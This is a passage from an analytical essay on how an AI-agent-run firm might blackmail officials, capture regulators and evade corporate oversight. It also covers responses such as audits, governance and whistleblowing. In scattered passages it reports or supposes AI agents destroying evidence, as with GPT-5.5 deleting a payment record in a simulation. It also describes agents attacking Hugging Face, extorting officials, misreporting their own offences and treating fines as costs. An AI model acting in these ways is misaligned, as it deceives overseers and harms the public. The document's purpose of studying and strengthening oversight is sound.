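The official needs a safe place to report the threat, which should be outside the official's own department and must not use any system that Firm A protects. Reporting also has to do the official less harm than giving in. In the earlier example, suppose a confidential office helps the official keep the job and prepare the family, which cuts the harm from $40,000 to $15,000. The bribe needed then rises from $10,000 to $35,000. US security clearance rules already work somewhat like this. A hidden affair can count against an employee because it makes the employee easier to pressure, but telling the employer about it counts in the employee's favour. The office cannot promise confidentiality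 for serious crimes, so some officials will still have a reason to give in.

The next task is to preserve the evidence. The official should keep the original message and not answer it without advice. An investigator then copies the message with its technical data, records who could have known the secret, and orders Firm A to keep its agents' logs. The investigator should act quickly because agents may help destroy evidence. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 removed a suspicious payment from a company's files at a founder's request. If the blackmail relies on a fabricated recording, the official's calendar and travel records for the supposed date may disprove it.

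The official should then step back from every decision that affects the suspected blackmailer, and a colleague needs to review the decisions the official has made since the threat arrived. But recusal can give blackmailers what they want because, as Dal Bó and colleagues point out, a group may use threats to remove an official in the hope of getting a friendlier one. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the replacement, ideally by lot from a list of qualified people, and keep the reason for the change confidential. If Firm A cannot predict who will take over, it gains much less by driving out a strict official.

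Victims still need protection after an arrest. Courts can keep the secret out of public documents, and the employer can pay for legal help if Firm A responds with lawsuits. After Montesinos went to prison, Peruvian judges gave dozens of the sexual recordings to the Catholic Church to return to the people in them. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, or to threaten to do so to coerce someone. Large platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

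Legal immunity would protect officials more broadly, but it would also protect corrupt ones. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption where courts are weak, because pressure groups there can easily threaten officials with false accusations. Immunity helps much less where courts reliably throw out such accusations. A narrower option is for the city to pay an official's legal costs and recover the money if a court finds the official guilty.

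Finally, the city should limit what Firm A can learn about its officials. A virus filter needs to examine a message for only a few seconds, so the contract can require Firm A to delete message contents within days. It can also bar the firm's agents from building profiles of named people and require the firm to send the city a record of every search. The deletion rule should not cover technical security logs, which investigators may need later. For the most sensitive posts, such as judges and competition officials, the government could run the mail system itself. It would then have to guard against one of its own officials collecting secrets as Hoover did, for example by requiring two people from different agencies to approve any search of an official's mail.

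## Recognising and limiting regulatory capture

An official who has no secrets and has never taken a bribe can still end up serving the industry they regulate. Suppose a regulator asks Firm A how often cyber defence software needs testing. Firm A's agents reply within an hour with a 200-page study that recommends one test every three years. Nobody at the regulator can check the study, so its recommendation becomes the rule. If the rule benefits Firm A and harms the public, this is regulatory capture. It requires no threat and often breaks no law, so it is hard to distinguish from the expert advice that every regulator needs.

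### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation and that it operates mostly for their benefit. He expected them to ask for subsidies, barriers against newcomers, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the 1930s. The railways wanted strict limits, but states where farmers owned many trucks tended to set looser ones.

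Stigler's explanation was that a few people gain a lot from such a rule while many people lose a little. If taxpayers bear the cost of the rule that was worth $200 million a year to Firm A's industry, each of America's roughly 130 million households pays about $1.50 a year. Hardly anyone will spend an evening reading a draft regulation to save $1.50, but Firm A can pay people or agents to work on nothing else. Even with this large advantage, an industry can lose. In the late 1970s Congress abolished rules that protected airlines from competition, although most airlines fought to keep them.

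Regulators also depend on companies for information. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1991 with a legislature, an agency and a firm that knows its own costs. Suppose the legislature pays Firm A $80 million a year to protect a ministry because it believes the work costs that much, when it really costs $60 million. If the agency discovers the real cost and doesn't report it, Firm A keeps the extra $20 million a year. The firm would therefore spend up to that amount on the agency's silence, perhaps by offering its officials well-paid jobs later.

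Such favours are inefficient because the firm has to disguise them. If Firm A must spend $4 to give an official $1 worth of benefit, it can offer the official at most $5 million of benefit to protect a secret worth $20 million. Gift bans and limits on later employment raise this cost. The legislature can also make the secret less valuable by paying Firm A its audited costs instead of a fixed price, but a firm that always recovers its costs has little reason to reduce them.

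Some capture involves no exchange. Officials may have studied with the industry's engineers, admire its leaders and meet them far more often than they meet anyone the rules protect. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". It is especially hard to prove because the officials believe what they say.

### A test for capture

A regulator's decision that favours a company may also be the right one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore use the term "regulatory capture" only for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest. To show capture, an investigator has to identify the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's action caused the move.

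People disagree about the public interest, so Carpenter asks investigators to state a version of it that others can challenge. For a cyber defence regulator, the public interest might be the largest reduction in successful intrusions for the money spent. If the regulator drops a test that used to find serious flaws, and nothing replaces it, policy has probably moved away from that goal.

Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. The investigator can compare the new rule with drafts that Firm A submitted, check the dates of meetings, and look at countries where Firm A sells nothing. If regulators in those countries dropped the same test in the same month, Firm A's lobbying is a poor explanation.

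Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, so repealing it makes sense. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, and repeal could give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

### Two studies of AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned media capture, and seven mentioned the social status of people in the industry. All of these can be lawful. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight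 on some goals.

Interviews can suggest where to look, but they can't show how often influence changes a law. Seventeen people are also too few for the ranking to mean much, and experts may mention visible channels of influence more often than private ones.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs. Two researchers then read each article and marked the mechanisms they found, for a total of 249 instances. The most common argument in favour of industry, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

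The share of articles that mentioned lobbying depended heavily on how the team chose them. Twenty-five came from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, and 40% of these mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters articles from a systematic search, and only 3% of those mentioned it. At first, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they could not agree on.

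The list is very broad for a study of capture. It includes companies that ignore copyright or privacy law, though a company can break a rule without influencing the people who wrote it. It also includes governments that adopt the industry's arguments, though they may have their own reasons for doing so. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. One of the researchers acknowledges in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. In terms of Carpenter and Moss's test, the study documents industry actions but does not establish whether they changed policy.

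### What state capture earned

There is better evidence on what firms gain when they buy laws. This is state capture, in which firms use illicit payments or pressure to shape laws and state decisions. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann, uses a 1999 survey of about 3,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries. It separates payments for laws and decrees from unpaid influence and from the petty bribes firms pay to get a permit or a lower tax bill.

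Firms gained no measurable benefit from petty bribes, and they benefited from buying laws only in countries where the practice was common. In those countries, firms that bought laws grew faster than those that did not and felt that their property was safer. The practice harmed the rest of the economy, since firms as a whole grew more slowly there.

Large old companies with ties to the state often got similar advantages without paying, and newer firms paid to compete with them. A prosecutor who looks for bribes around Firm A may therefore find them at a smaller rival, while Firm A gets its advantages through its connections. The survey is limited because it asked managers about payments by "firms like yours", and because firms that were already growing quickly may have had more money for bribes.

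### What AI companies spend on elections

AI money in American politics is mostly lawful, and some of it is publicly disclosed. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks have opposing goals.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | $125 million raised |
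| Public First | Anthropic, about half of the total | Stronger safeguards | $80 million raised |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Influence on state elections | $65 million planned |

The totals for the first two networks come from federal filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Meta's plans. Not all of this money pays for campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

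Lobbying costs far less. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter went to one New York primary, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

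The networks did badly in November as well. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money may still achieve more than election results show. Sledge says the networks borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward friends. A legislator who saw $8 million of advertisements against Bores might drop an AI bill, and no filing would record the decision. Investigators could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the New York primary, in states where the networks were active and in states where they were not.

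The filings can also conceal how the money moved. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

A company like Firm A could easily afford campaigns on this scale. The extra profit from its market power would match everything Leading the Future raised in two and a half months.

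### Where lobbying becomes a crime

US antitrust law allows a firm to ask the government for a monopoly. The Supreme Court established this in its 1961 *Noerr* decision, in which truckers had sued a group of railways for running a publicity campaign to get laws passed against trucking. The railways had campaigned through supposedly independent groups and wanted to destroy their competitors, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence legislation. In *Pennington* (1965) it extended this to lobbying of executive officials. The rule protects the right to petition the government, which companies could seldom use if they lost it whenever they stood to gain.

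The protection doesn't cover a sham, in which the company uses the process itself to hurt a competitor and does not care about the outcome. A lawsuit is a sham if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company brings it to burden a rival. If Firm A's agents filed 300 baseless complaints with a licensing board to delay a competitor's security clearance, the competitor could try to sue under this exception. Some appeals courts look at the whole series of filings in such cases, which helps a competitor facing an agent that can write a new complaint every minute.

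European law is stricter on dominant firms that mislead officials. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the drug company AstraZeneca had abused its dominance by giving patent offices misleading information to keep cheaper competitors off the market.

The right to lobby does not include bribing officials. Bribery involving a US federal official carries a maximum prison term of 15 years. But the Supreme Court has narrowed federal bribery law, including in the case of Virginia's governor Bob McDonnell. He and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. In 2016 the Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction because arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". Prosecutors must show that the official made a decision on a specific matter, agreed to make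 one, or pressed another official to do so.

In *Snyder* (2024), a truck dealer paid the mayor of Portage, Indiana, $13,000 after the city had bought about $1.1 million worth of its trucks. The US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the federal statute on state and local corruption covers bribes but not rewards that weren't agreed beforehand. A separate federal law still forbids such rewards to federal officials, and state laws may forbid them to state and local officials.

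A patient company can exploit this. If Firm A's agents always hire helpful mayors as consultants a year later, other mayors will learn what to expect without anyone proposing a deal. One payment would prove little, but a pattern across twenty cities could help persuade a jury that there was an understanding. Investigators should therefore compare Firm A's payments to former officials with those officials' decisions.

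### Applying the test to California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems, but no company has to hire one. Anthropic endorsed it in August, and OpenAI did so hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Their support raises the question of whether the industry captured the law.

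One reasonable view of the public interest is that competent outsiders who don't depend on AI companies should check the most dangerous systems. The governor's expert panel had recommended third-party assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

Amendments to the bill removed both a legal protection for developers and a means of regulating them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. Later versions dropped this presumption, which would have made it harder for injured people to sue. By July the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed the commission and the standards on August 24.

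Someone who suspects capture would argue that, in the August changes, the industry got rid of the strongest part of the bill, the commission, and then praised what was left. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the commission's removal a day after it happened. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company pay the organisation that assesses it, at market rates and whatever the result. It also requires the working groups that help to identify standards to include engineers from competing AI companies.

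The law's defenders can answer that the trade group still opposed the bill after the changes, partly because it feared that voluntary audits would become necessary in practice. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version, lists several safety and consumer groups as supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also notes that both companies supported an Illinois bill with compulsory yearly audits, so they do not seem to favour only weak laws. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Such a wide majority is compatible with capture, but a modest and sensible law would also be expected to win one.

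The August changes look like a move towards the industry's position. It is much less clear that the industry caused them, because legislators may have wanted to save money or secure the governor's signature. The best evidence would be the messages that companies, legislators and the governor's office exchanged between July 1 and August 24. The date of Anthropic's endorsement also matters, because an endorsement before August 24 would have been for a stronger bill. At most, the public record suggests weak capture of a law that is still better than nothing.

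### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Some critics think that AI safety rules are a product of capture. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety rule costs every supplier $5 million a year, Firm A pays less than 0.1% of its revenue, a rival with $1 billion in sales pays 0.5%, and a start-up with $20 million in sales pays 25%. Stigler's theory predicts that large firms will ask for this kind of rule.

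Legislators can respond by exempting smaller firms. The main duties in California's earlier AI safety law, SB 53, apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. Such an exemption solves only part of the problem. A $500 million threshold would not help Firm A's two smaller rivals, which each earn $1 billion, and large customers may demand the same safety documents from exempt suppliers.

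The industry's spending is also hard to explain if safety rules mainly benefit the leading developers. The largest network raised $125 million to support light regulation, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about rules that are too weak. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, because the industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep competitors out. But AI companies' interests differ from one another, and a developer that already runs expensive tests may gain from a law that forces its competitors to do the same, even if it sincerely believes in the tests.

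A rule that protects the public can also protect an incumbent from competition. Legislators should therefore ask what danger each requirement reduces and whether a cheaper version for small companies would work as well. If Firm A proposes that every supplier keep 500 certified staff, legislators should be suspicious of the number, particularly because Firm A employs almost nobody and could ask for an exception for its AI agents.

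### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard works against every kind of capture.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of meetings, drafts and spending | Secret influence | Somebody has to read the records |
| Cooling-off periods before officials join the industry | Jobs as a delayed reward | They may discourage experts from joining the government |
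| In-house expertise | Dependence on the firm's information | Companies can offer higher salaries |
| Independent funding | Pressure on evaluators and researchers | Politicians can cut public money |
| Overlapping authorities | Control of a single regulator | Duplicate work and conflicting rules |
| Private lawsuits | A regulator's failure to act | They are slow and expensive |

In-house expertise is probably the best investment, because a regulator that can't judge Firm A's study can't make good use of most other safeguards either. The regulator could start with a small team that repeats the most important calculation in every industry study it receives. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in civil society as well as in government.

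Independent funding matters because even careful evaluators may depend on the company they are examining. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not mean METR's findings were biased, but few evaluators could have paid for that much computing themselves. A levy on all large developers could cover these costs, provided that a statute sets the rate and the companies cannot choose who gets the money.

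Several regulators are harder to capture than one. If a firm had a 30% chance of capturing each of three independent regulators, its chance of capturing all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three relied on the same study by the firm, that chance could be close to 30%. Separate regulators therefore also need separate sources of information.

The dispute over national AI rules is partly about this safeguard. Leading the Future wants federal law to override state laws, which would leave one authority to persuade instead of many. Its supporters reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. Congress could address much of this concern by setting a common technical standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it.

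Lawsuits by competitors or injured citizens help when a regulator does nothing. In US antitrust cases, a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. But a competitor generally cannot sue Firm A under antitrust law for the lobbying that produced a bad rule. It can instead ask a court to strike down the rule, for example because the agency ignored important evidence.

### Automated lobbying and comments

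Firm A's agents could write a different letter to every US legislator, each with figures for that legislator's district. US disclosure law may not cover this work. It defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. An AI agent is not an individual and has no working hours, so a company whose agents write all its letters might have no lobbyist to register. Congress could close the gap by basing the duty to report on the number of contacts and the money spent, regardless of who or what writes the letters.

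Cooling-off rules have a similar gap. They mostly restrict former officials' contact with their old agency, but often let them advise a company in private. A former regulator could spend a month explaining to Firm A's agents how each colleague makes decisions, and the agents could use this knowledge for years. But a company with almost no staff has fewer jobs to offer, so regulators should look more closely at consulting fees and shares.

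Public consultations are the most obvious weak point. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign against the rules, funded by large broadband companies, was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and a college student who supported the rules submitted more than 7.7 million. Contractors committed the fraud in the broadband campaign, and the attorney general did not find that the companies knew about it. A company that delegates its campaign to AI agents could likewise say it did not know about any fraud they committed.

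Most of those comments were easy to recognise because they repeated a few texts. Language models can write millions of comments that share only their conclusion. The number should not matter in principle, since a consultation is not a vote, but US agencies have to respond to significant new points. If Firm A's agents send 50,000 different technical objections and an official needs five minutes to read each one, reading them takes about two years of full-time work, and the delay alone may be worth a lot to Firm A.

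An agency can use its own AI models to group comments by argument and then answer each argument once. It should not rent those models from a company with an interest in the rule, and officials should read a random sample of comments to check the grouping. They can also ask some of the people named on comments whether they wrote them. Requiring proof of identity for every comment would stop more fraud but also discourage people who fear their employer, so a better rule would let the agency verify names without publishing them.

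Cheap agents could also help the people who normally lose. The household in the earlier example has only $1.50 at stake, but an agent might read the draft rule for a few cents and alert a consumer group if it finds a problem. That would weaken the advantage Stigler described. But Firm A would still have the money to run many more agents, and it would know its real costs, which no household's agent could find in the public file.

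## Checking the company from inside: directors, auditors and whistleblowers

Firm A's directors can see costs and plans that never appear in public records, and they can stop an unlawful scheme before any regulator learns of it. The law requires them to watch for such schemes, but courts rarely hold directors liable when they don't.

### What directors owe

More than half of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what duties American directors have. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being, but a corporation needs only one. Firm A could therefore appoint a single person to sign whatever its agents prepare, though that person would still have all of a director's duties.

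One of directors' duties is to try to make sure that the company has a system for reporting trouble to them, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals.

The Delaware Supreme Court gave this duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers didn't pass on worrying test results. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court replied that this didn't show any board oversight. According to Paul Hastings' *Caremark Is Not a Chimera*, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor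 the risks that are "essential and mission critical" to their company. Gibson Dunn (2019) adds that a director who makes no such effort breaches the duty of loyalty. This matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Firm A's agents are both its product and its workforce, so a court could reasonably treat their obedience to the law as mission critical. But the agents also write the reports. If directors receive only the pricing agent's summary, they are relying on that agent to report its own offences, so they need some records that no agent has selected.

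Suppose the agents send 500,000 messages a month to people outside the firm, and 50 of them are unlawful offers to rivals. A director who reads 1,000 messages at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the 50. If only 2,000 of the messages went to rivals, a director who reads 100 of those at random has a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one unlawful offer. The board should therefore decide which contacts are dangerous and sample those heavily.

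Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts the company chose with care. The statute refers to people, so a director who relied only on an AI agent's report may not have this protection. Having a competent human check the report would be safer.

Directors also may not break the law for profit. If Firm A joined a cartel that raised its prices by 10%, the firm would earn an extra $600 million a year. With a 20% chance of a $1 billion penalty, the expected cost is $200 million, so the cartel looks profitable. Under Delaware law the directors still cannot choose it, even if they sincerely believe it will enrich the shareholders. The Court of Chancery restated this rule in 2011 in a case about Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners. An agent that maximises profit and treats fines as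 an ordinary expense makes the calculation that the rule forbids, so a board should not approve such an objective.

### Why shareholders rarely win

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a judicial description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show bad faith, and proof that a reporting system worked badly is usually not enough. Under the traditional standard, according to Wachtell Lipton's *The Delaware Supreme Court Refines the Rules of Risk Management* (2019), they must show an "utter failure" to try to set one up.

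The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first ask the board to sue or show that too many directors could not judge the request impartially. They also need specific facts before they can demand evidence in court. They can inspect some company records beforehand, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which would normally exclude an AI agent's logs. If the board never discussed its agents, shareholders may be able to use the gap in the minutes as evidence, as they did with Blue Bell's. But a board that received a reassuring summary each quarter would be hard to sue.

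Some claims do lead to settlements. Blue Bell's directors settled for $60 million, and in 2021 Boeing's settled for $237.5 million over how they had overseen the 737 Max, after two of the airliners had crashed. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. But companies can reincorporate in a state where shareholders find it harder to sue. Texas now lets listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf.

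The biggest gap is in companies with one owner. These suits exist to protect shareholders, so if Firm A's owner holds all the shares and approves of the cartel, nobody is left to sue the directors unless the firm becomes insolvent. The public bodies that overpaid would have to rely on competition law.

### Who can remove the person in charge

In most companies the shareholders elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. A founder with a majority of the votes can block a dismissal by replacing the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings.

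OpenAI tried to avoid such dependence on one person by putting a nonprofit in charge. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI agents had done the staff's work, the threat would have been much weaker. That weakness might help an honest board remove a bad chief executive, but it would equally help an owner resist a revolt by honest staff.

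In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court but let it proceed that October on conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

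One weakness of these conditions is that the foundation needs only two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company could also be running it. Another is that the committee's special power concerns safety, so if OpenAI misled a regulator or made an unlawful donation, the foundation would have to use its ordinary power to replace directors.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and an independent trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the revised prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide how those votes are cast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove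 a majority of the board.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust would have to persuade the directors it chose, or replace them with others who would vote to dismiss him. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which makes them more independent than ordinary investors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good general governance body than one concerned with AI safety. General governance skills may be more useful than AI safety expertise for detecting bribery or price-fixing.

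KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules, including one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. The company has a separate safety and risk committee with two outside members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

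If the board of an AI-directed firm dismisses the chief executive, the AI agents may go on taking that person's orders for as long as he or she holds the administrator passwords. The board should be able to cancel this access itself and should rehearse doing so with a technician who does not report to the chief executive.

### Outside inspection

Several new laws and promises let outsiders examine AI companies, but most concern physical danger and cyberattacks. They differ greatly in how much an inspector can see and in what happens after a bad finding.

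| Check | Who inspects | What they see | Does it cover political conduct? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No required auditor; the developer reports to the state | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Only extortion in a catastrophe | The attorney general can seek a civil penalty |
| California's AB 1405, registration required from 2029 | A registered auditor, if someone commissions an audit | Whatever the client gives access to | Possibly, if a state law covers the conduct | The client receives the report and advice |
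| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor every year | All material reasonably necessary, unredacted | Only extortion in a catastrophe | The state gets the report, the public a redacted copy; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office, with no required auditor | Safety plans and incident reports | Only extortion in a catastrophe | The attorney general can seek a civil penalty |
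| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's controls and monitoring | No | The company is expected to fix the problem |
| Pledge of embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside the laboratory | Depends on their agreement with the company | Depends on the agreement | No legal consequence |

The three states with frontier AI laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. The Illinois definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The conduct it covers includes extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight, but not price-fixing or bribery. An agent that blackmailed one city official would fall far below the threshold.

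These laws may not cover Firm A at all. They apply to developers that train very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Firm A earns $6 billion, but it may rent its models rather than train them. In that case its supplier would face the yearly audit in Illinois, and the auditor would have no reason to read Firm A's emails to mayors.

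Illinois requires the strictest inspection. Its auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Lawyers disagree about the audit's scope. Levi and colleagues say it covers compliance with the whole act, while DLA Piper (2026) and another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, say it covers only the section on the developer's safety framework. On the narrower reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the company had reported its accidents on time.

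AB 1405 regulates the auditors instead of the companies. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells audits of an AI system's compliance with California law to register, starting in 2029. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, may not assess their own work, and may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed this, so auditors who hope to work for the client soon after the audit still have a reason to be lenient.

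AB 1405 is usefully broader than the other laws because it covers audits of compliance with any state law. If Firm A hired someone to check that its pricing agents obeyed California's ban on coercive pricing algorithms, the auditor would have to register. But AB 1405 doesn't require Firm A to order the audit, and only Firm A receives the findings. A public buyer can solve both problems by requiring an audit and a copy of the report in its contract.

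Financial auditing shows the risk of letting the client choose the inspector. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress then required listed companies to have independent directors hire the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. An AI auditor of Firm A should likewise answer to someone other than the chief executive.

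### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, an internal team tests the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again, and an independent board committee receives the results.

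The design is sensible because an auditor who finds a problem can take it to directors who did not create it. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass after very different examinations. Companies can also leave the accord without penalty. It covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission.

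The companies agreed at a meeting on December 3 to hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027. Regulators can at least check whether each company met these dates. A published case of a company delaying a model after an auditor objected would be more informative.

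Embedded evaluators could see more than a yearly auditor because they work inside the laboratory. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Daily access makes it harder for a company to present a selective account of events. It also makes friendships with staff likely, and an evaluator who needs the company's permission to enter or publish has a reason to avoid offending it. Their agreement with the company should let evaluators report serious findings to a public authority without asking the company first, and it should fix their term so that the company can't end it early.

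### Whistleblowers in a company with few employees

Suppose each person who knows about a crime has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92% if 50 people know, but only 14% if three do. The people left in an AI-directed firm may also be the owner's closest associates, so the real chance could be lower.

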